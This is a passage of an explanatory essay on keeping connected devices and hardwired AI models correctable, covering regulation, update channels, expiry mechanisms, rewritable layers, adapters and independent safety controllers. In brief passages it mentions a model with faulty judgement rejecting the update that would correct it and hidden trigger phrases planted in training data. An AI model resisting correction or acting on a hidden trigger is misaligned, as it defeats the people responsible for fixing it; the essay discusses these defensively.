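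If the toy gave a child dangerous advice without outside interference, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not help. Its preamble leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other EU laws. Authorities could use those laws to take the toy off the market, but they could not make its model correctable.

A maker could also avoid the Act by leaving out the data connection. Orrick explains that a data connection must carry encoded information, so a charging cable that supplies only power presumably wouldn't count. The easiest way to escape the duty to provide updates is therefore to remove the only route by which they could arrive. This is partly reasonable for security, because a stranger can't hack the toy from a distance, but it doesn't help if the model gives bad advice.

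The infusion pump is outside the Cyber Resilience Act because EU medical device law has its own requirements for managing risks and securing software. In the United States, section 524B would require the maker to plan for patches before it could sell the pump, so a model that created a security risk and could not be corrected should have difficulty getting authorised. Section 524B concerns cybersecurity, so if the model recommended the wrong dose for certain patients without an attacker's involvement, the ordinary rules on unsafe devices and recalls would apply instead.

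The hospital would probably switch off the model's recommendations and let nurses set the dose, if the pump allowed it. The pump would then lose a function, as the Contec monitor did when it was patched. If the model controlled the dose directly and staff couldn't override it, the hospital would have to replace the pump.

Injured patients might also be able to claim compensation under the EU's law on defective products, revised in 2024, which can make manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of security updates could trigger this liability if it causes damage. A maker that has sold thousands of pumps with a model it can't correct would have to consider such claims, whichever safety law applies.

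Both European Acts exclude the military drone, provided that its purpose is exclusively military. Armies also buy commercial drones, and a drone sold to both farmers and soldiers doesn't meet this condition, although a version modified only for the army does. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble encourages governments to protect excluded products at least as well as those the Act covers, but this isn't binding.

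A defence ministry can still demand correctable models when it buys drones. If it accepts drones with hardwired models and a fault is found later, it can only replace the chips, ground the drones or fly them with the fault, unless the contract obliges the maker to remedy it.

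## What can be built in before a device or model goes out of reach?

A maker can prepare for undiscovered flaws by giving a product a date when it shuts off, an update channel that is hard to hijack, or a small part that stays rewritable. A shutoff date wastes products that still work, and a rewritable part fixes only some flaws. An update channel fixes the most, but anyone who hijacks it controls every device at once.

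*Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a Black Hat conference talk by the security specialist Dan Geer (2014), presented a dilemma about remote management, a channel through which a maker can update or control a device. If a device has no remote management, somebody has to visit every unit to fix a flaw discovered late. Geer thought this was usually infeasible because there are too many devices, nobody can find them all, and some are in places that people can't get back to. If a device does have remote management, skilled attackers will concentrate on it. Once they break in, they can keep control for a long time, and the owner is unlikely to notice.

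Geer therefore proposed that a device without remote management must be "certain to die no later than some fixed time", and that a device with remote management must protect itself well enough to be "capable of refusing a command".

Leaving out an update channel prevents attacks on that channel, but attackers can still use the device's ordinary inputs. Geer (2014), in *APT in a World of Rising Interdependence*, pointed out that skilled attackers can take over a device that its own maker can't repair. They send it input that its programmers didn't expect, which can make the software do things nobody intended.

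### 100,000 devices with one flaw

To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose a maker sells 100,000 devices at once, each lasts 15 years, and someone discovers a serious flaw at the end of year 4. One device that runs for a year with the flaw counts as one device-year of exposure.

| Design | Exposure (device-years) | Service lost (device-years) |
|---|---|---|
| No update channel | 1,100,000 | 0 |
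| Updates reach 60% of devices after six months | 470,000 | 0 |
| Every device stops at the end of year 7 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| A device stops at the end of year 7 unless it has the update | 150,000 | 320,000 |

Without an update channel, all 100,000 devices stay exposed for the remaining 11 years, a total of 1.1 million device-years. With updates, all of them are exposed for half a year, and the 40,000 that never get the patch are exposed for another 10.5 years, a total of 470,000 device-years. With a fixed end date, all of them are exposed for three years, a total of 300,000 device-years, but owners lose eight years of use from every device.

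Expiry has the lowest exposure of the first three designs, but it is not necessarily the best. Compared with updates, it avoids 170,000 device-years of exposure but loses 800,000 device-years of service, so it is worthwhile only if a year of exposure is at least 4.7 times as bad as a year without the device. This may be true of a camera that could join a botnet, since the owner can buy another, but probably not of a hospital scanner behind a good firewall.

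The ranking also depends on when someone finds the flaw. If they find it at the end of year 1, updates leave 590,000 device-years of exposure, slightly fewer than the 600,000 under expiry. If they find it at the end of year 8, updates leave 310,000 and expiry leaves none, because every device has already stopped. Expiry is therefore most useful against flaws found late, as most of those in D-Link's discontinued products were.

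The assumption about updates may be too optimistic. Abbott's pacemaker update had reached only about a quarter of the implanted devices after two years. At that rate, exposure here would be 875,000 device-years, not much less than with no update channel. Some updates are slow for technical reasons. Geer cites a calculation by Kelly Ziegler that patching an entire smart electricity grid would take a year, largely because the firmware is big and the power lines that carry it are slow.

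In the last design, each update extends the device's life, so only the 40,000 unpatched devices stop in year 7. This design has the lowest exposure and loses less than half as much service as expiry for all. But it makes every owner dependent on the maker. If the maker closes or loses interest, all the devices stop. A reader of LWN's *Geer* (2013), a post about an earlier version of Geer's argument, objected that endless updates are a way to enforce planned obsolescence and remote control. That is too harsh on ordinary security patches, but a dishonest maker could use this design that way.

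### What if attackers seize the channel?

Geer called hostile takeover the "paramount risk" of every automatic update scheme. The table ignores it. Suppose an attacker seizes the channel at the end of year 5 and keeps it until the last device wears out. That is 1,000,000 device-years under the attacker's control. A device that an attacker controls is worse than one that is merely vulnerable, so let each of these years count as ten extra device-years of exposure. If the probability of a takeover is *p*, the expected total for the updatable device is

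470,000 + 10,000,000 × *p*.

This expected total exceeds the 1,100,000 of the device with no channel when *p* is above 6.3%, and the maker would then have done better to leave the channel out. Even a smaller risk changes the comparison with expiry. At 5%, the expected total is 970,000, and expiry becomes the better choice once a year of exposure is 1.2 times as bad as a year without the device, instead of 4.7 times.

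These thresholds assume that the attacker never loses control. If the maker regained the channel after a month, a takeover would add only about 83,000 device-years on the same weighting, so having an update channel would be better than having none even if a takeover were certain. A maker should therefore put at least as much effort into recovering from a takeover as into preventing one. Geer was pessimistic about recovery because the attacker can use the channel to stay hidden and lock the maker out.

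An attacker might also destroy the devices. Geer described an attack on home routers that would make each one stop accepting commands, send the same instructions to neighbouring routers and then erase its own firmware. Owners would have to replace the routers, probably with ones that have similar flaws.

One defence is a second copy of the software. Android phones and some small devices keep two copies, update one while the other runs, and can return to the old copy if the new one fails. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* that this doubles the memory needed, to more than many small devices have. A compressed language model of 4 gigabytes would need 8 gigabytes. An attacker who controls the update channel for long enough can also overwrite both copies. A factory copy in read-only memory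 would survive, and an owner could restore it by pressing a button on the device. The factory copy would still have its old flaws, but the maker could start patching again.

A device usually decides whether to refuse a command by checking the command's digital signature. The Hitachi controllers at the Polish wind farms could have done this, but their owners hadn't switched the check on. Even a working check fails if attackers have stolen the maker's signing key, because their update then looks genuine. To guard against that, a device might keep some settings out of the channel's reach, like the physical switch on Rockwell's controllers. It might also wait a week before installing any update, so that the maker has time to notice a false one and warn people. In the example, a week's delay for the 60,000 devices that take the patch would add only about 1,150 device-years of exposure.

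In a product with an AI model, the update software should make this check rather than the model, because a model with faulty judgement might reject the update that would correct it.

Updates can also do harm without an attacker, as Abbott's did to a few heart patients and OpenAI's did to GPT-4o. Both cases are reasons to send an update to a few devices before the rest. They don't justify leaving out the update channel, which OpenAI also used to undo the damage.

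### Making devices stop on time

A device that has to stop in year 7 needs a way to track the date. Many devices get the date from the internet. An attacker who could fake it might stop all 100,000 devices in an afternoon, or hold the date still so that they never expired. A chip could instead count time itself by burning a one-way fuse for each month of operation and stopping after the 84th. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so an attacker couldn't extend the device's life. An attacker who controlled the software might still burn the fuses early, so a separate circuit should do the counting.

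Some devices must not stop working, and applying Geer's rule literally to a pacemaker would kill a patient who depended on it. But the rule can apply to only the device's connection. Abbott offered to switch off the radio in defibrillators that could not take its update, and Contec's patch removed networking from its monitor. A maker could build in the same change from the start, so that in year 7 a pacemaker stopped accepting radio commands but kept pacing, though doctors would lose remote monitoring. For a router, losing the connection would be the same as ordinary expiry, because a router is useless without one.

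Waste is a harder objection to answer. If devices stop after 7 years instead of 15, owners need more than twice as many to get the same years of use, and makers profit from selling them. Buying a replacement also may not reduce exposure, because the new device may have the same kinds of flaw as the old one, as Geer said of routers.

The case for expiry is somewhat stronger when the product contains a model that will go out of date. The maker could set the model to expire and leave the rest of the product working. For example, a lock that recognises faces could go back to using a key. The owner would lose only the face recognition, whose accuracy nobody had checked for years.

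### Landmines that deactivate themselves

Armies have used expiring devices for decades. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), also called *Amended Protocol II*, has 107 parties. It specifies how reliably anti-personnel mines must stop working if they are scattered by aircraft or artillery, or placed outside marked areas. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

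The second limit is achievable because the two mechanisms work separately. If 10% of mines fail to explode on time and the backup fails in 1% of those, one in 1,000 stays active. In American mines, the first mechanism is a timer that starts at launch and later sets off the explosive. The second is the battery, which runs down within 90 to 120 days and disables the mine if the timer has failed. A battery is a good backup because it runs down without a clock or command, so nobody can delay it.

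In a 2002 report, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the claims for these mines with their record in the 1991 Gulf War. The military office in charge of them said tests of almost 67,000 mines had left none live, and self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time. An Army manual, however, stated that 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended. American forces used about 118,000 of the mines in the war, so about 12 should have failed if the 99.99% figure was right. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

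The Department of Defense disputed the contractor's count. The contractor had reported 746 failed mines of one anti-tank type, but American forces had fired only 432 of that type, so either the contractor misidentified some or the military's records were incomplete. Excluding that type still leaves 1,231 failed mines, about 100 times the expected number. Later Army tests found failure rates of more than 7% and 10% for two versions of the disputed type. The manual's failure rate of 2% to 5% is therefore much more believable than the office's 0.01%.

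The figures may disagree partly because they measure different things. A mine that fails to explode on time can still become inactive when its battery runs flat. The Department of Defense claimed in 2020 that only 6 in 1 million American mines would still be active after a set period, counting only mines in which both mechanisms fail. The claim may be true of the trigger, but a mine with a flat battery still contains explosive. Some of the contractor's staff thought mines had gone off without any apparent cause more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

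The mines' record is encouraging for ordinary products. If 5% of the 100,000 devices in the example failed to stop in year 7, they would add 40,000 device-years of exposure to the 300,000. That failure rate would be alarming in a minefield but acceptable for cameras. However, people found far more failures in the desert than the tests had predicted. A maker should therefore expect its expiry mechanism to fail more often in use than in the laboratory, and should add a second one that works differently.

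### Code that nobody should be able to rewrite

Some parts of a device should be unchangeable, especially a chip's first start-up code. As MITRE's *Missing Immutable Root of Trust in Hardware* explains, if the key that this code uses to check signatures is in rewritable memory, attackers can replace it with their own and sign their own software. The code and the key must therefore both be in memory that nobody can write to once the maker has set it.

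Two deliberately flawed chip designs from hacking contests show opposite mistakes in controlling changes to start-up code. In the 2019 design, which MITRE uses as an example, the memory for the start-up code was writable, so an attacker could replace the code. MITRE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code* describes the 2021 design, which had a second memory for corrected start-up code and a selector to choose between the two. The designers had wired both positions of the selector to the original memory, so the chip could never use the corrected code. Each mistake was in a line or two of the design and would have been permanent in a finished chip.

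A sensible compromise is to make the unchangeable part as small as possible. Another LWN reader guessed that programmers can write a bug-free program of about 100 kilobytes, given many years of work, and cited the 17-kilobyte start-up code in Nintendo's Wii console as an example. This is only an informed guess, but the permanent flaws in the Switch and in Apple's phones fit it, since both involved USB, which is complicated for start-up code to handle.

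Chips can also correct read-only code without rewriting it. Zhou and colleagues do this with breakpoints, a debugging feature on many small processors. The chip stores the address of the faulty instruction. When the processor reaches that address, it interrupts the program, runs a short replacement routine from ordinary memory, and returns to a point after the fault. The team fixed 102 published flaws on three processor families while the devices kept running. Each fix took fewer than 260 clock cycles, or less than 3 microseconds on a 100-megahertz chip, so the delay would probably be acceptable even in a heart monitor or a factory controller.

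Most such processors have only two to eight breakpoints, so a maker that relied on this method for read-only code would soon run out. The replacement routines disappear when the power goes off, so the device has to load them again each time it starts. They therefore can't correct a flaw like the Switch's, which attackers use before anything else has loaded. Zhou and colleagues' method also requires a small update program on the device, which the maker has to include before the sale.

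If the maker has gone, somebody else may be able to repair the firmware. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) describes a tool that finds the instructions that changed in the corrected version of an open-source component and transplants them into the old firmware. The tool fixed 76% of the flaws it targeted in a benchmark and 96% in firmware from 30 real devices. It needs the source code of the corrected component, so it could not have fixed Broadcom's proprietary Wi-Fi software. It also can't repair devices that accept only signed firmware, such as Apple's HomePod. Jänich and colleagues argue that cheap devices often lack such checks, so outsiders can repair them because of the same carelessness that made the repair necessary.

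A maker could help by arranging for outsiders to take over when support ends. Geer wanted the law to require companies to publish any code they abandon. An LWN reader replied that attackers would study the published code too, and would have the easier job. Publishing an AI model would help less than publishing firmware, because nobody can copy a corrected behaviour from one model's weights into another's the way an outsider can copy a corrected function between programs.

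### Leaving part of a model rewritable

A hardwired model can still have a rewritable part. In a model that recognises pictures, most of the layers typically turn the picture into features, a list of numbers describing things like edges, textures and shapes. The last layer combines these into a score for each possible label. In *HaShiFlex*, Herbst, Pellauer and Reda (2025) designed a chip that hardwires every layer except the last, which can be rewritten. They rounded each hardwired weight to a power of two, so that multiplying by it takes only wiring.

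Nobody has made the chip, and the results come from design software and simulation. The team used MobileNetV2, a small model that extracts 1,280 features and sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The rewritable last layer has 1.28 million weights, and its arithmetic circuit covers 0.24 square millimetres out of about 220 for the whole model. The layer has a much larger effect on speed, because it needs 3,300 clock cycles for each picture. The chip would process 1.21 million pictures a second, compared with 4 million if this layer were hardwired too.

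The first of these speeds is probably a little high. It assumes four copies of the model on a chip of 880 square millimetres, but the team gives 850 as the largest size a factory can print. Three copies would process about 900,000 pictures a second. Most products need far less speed. A security camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second, so its maker could keep the last layer rewritable without a noticeable slowdown.

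The rewritable layer lets the chip be used for new tasks. Herbst and colleagues retrained only that layer to recognise kinds of flower, pet and food, and it learned all three reasonably well. Both the chip and the original model with the same layers frozen did badly on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, because the fixed layers are designed for 224 by 224.

Rounding the weights had already reduced accuracy on the standard test from 72% to 68%. Retraining the last layer might recover some of this loss, but it can't restore information that the fixed layers discard. If two different pictures produce the same 1,280 features, any last layer will give them the same label. If a driving model's fixed layers produced the same features for a person in a wheelchair and a shopping trolley, retraining the last layer couldn't teach the model to distinguish them.

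The same limit applies to pictures made to fool the model. An attacker with a copy of the fixed layers can alter a harmless picture until its features closely match those of an explicit one. Changing the last layer could stop attacks that depend on the old one, but it wouldn't help much here, because the new layer would receive nearly the same features for both pictures.

An adapter works deeper inside the model, adding a small correction to the weights of a fixed layer. The correction is usually the product of two narrow grids of numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Two grids of 4,096 by 16 contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A chip such as Taalas's HC1 can therefore store adapters in rewritable memory even when it has no room for a second copy of the model.

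Because adapters can change many layers, they can correct faults that a new last layer can't, such as a habit of flattering users. But an adapter can change each layer in only a limited number of ways, so it may not be able to supply a large body of missing knowledge. It can also have the same side effects as any other retraining. And a maker can't train an adapter to remove a hidden trigger phrase that the maker doesn't know about.

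An adapter is also an update channel, so it carries the risk that Geer described. Attackers who can write to the adapter memory can make the model misbehave without changing any hardwired weights. The device should check an adapter's signature as carefully as it would check new firmware, and be able to run without an adapter if the latest one turns out to be bad.

### A simple controller that can take over

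A maker can limit the harm from a faulty model without correcting it. Suppose a model controls the heater in a tank to save energy, and the water must never exceed 90 °C. A separate controller with its own thermometer can cut the power if the water gets too hot. Engineers sometimes call this a Simplex architecture. The protection doesn't depend on why the model made a mistake, so it works against errors, attacks and undiscovered flaws, as network separation does for a factory controller.

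The controller has to act before the water reaches the 90 °C limit. If the heater can raise the temperature by 2 degrees a minute, the controller checks once a minute, and the hot element adds another 3 degrees after the power goes off, the controller must cut the power at 85 °C. The water may then reach 87 °C before the next check and 90 °C after it. This means the model can't use the top five degrees, even when there is good reason to. A faster thermometer would recover up to two of them.

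A relief valve protects a boiler in much the same way, but a controller can also keep the service going in a simpler form instead of stopping the machine. Abbott's pacemakers did this by pacing at a fixed rate during their update. This backup mode worked for nearly everyone, although some defibrillators with a hardware fault got stuck in it. Makers need to test that a device can return to normal operation as well as switch to the backup mode.

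The controller needs its own processor. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the model's processor can change the limits too, as happened in the attacks on American factory controllers. The controller should also be simple enough for engineers to check completely, since it may be just as hard to update as the model.

A simple controller that enforces fixed limits can't correct errors within those limits. If an insulin pump's controller allows doses of up to 10 units, it will stop a dose of 50, but not a dose of 6 when the patient needs 4. Lowering the maximum to 5 would prevent this mistake but also block the correct dose for a patient who needs 8. The controller may lack the information about the patient needed to tell these cases apart, and if it used a model to distinguish them, it would no longer be simple.

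Some tasks have no safe limits that a simple device can measure. A lock makes the same movement whether it opens for its owner or for a stranger's altered photograph. No simple sensor can tell when a talking toy is giving bad advice. The maker could add a second AI model to check what the toy is about to say, but the same input might fool both models, and the second would need corrections of its own.

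### Parts that somebody can swap

If a maker puts the whole model on a plug-in module, the module can be replaced with one that holds a corrected model. Li's proposed chip in a laptop slot would allow this. A new module can correct any fault in the weights, including faults in the features that HaShiFlex makes permanent and a learned response to a trigger phrase hidden in the training data. It can't correct a poor camera, a faulty connector or bad start-up code elsewhere in the device, and it can't run a much larger model if the slot doesn't supply enough power.

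Swapping modules is slow, but it can work well if enough owners take part. In the example of 100,000 devices, if technicians replace modules at a steady rate for two years and reach 90% of the devices, exposure is 200,000 device-years. That is less than half as much as with updates that reach 60% after six months, and no device has to stop early. If technicians reach only a quarter of the devices, as Abbott did, exposure is 850,000 device-years. The maker also has to pay for up to 90,000 new chips and visits, so it will probably swap modules only for expensive products or dangerous faults.

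The slot needs protection too, because a thief could open a door lock by plugging in a false module. The lock should therefore check that the module comes from the maker. But if the maker closes without passing on its signing key, nobody else can produce a module that the lock will accept. The maker could leave the key with a trusted organisation, to use only if the maker stops supporting the lock. That organisation would have to guard the key for as long as the locks stayed in use.
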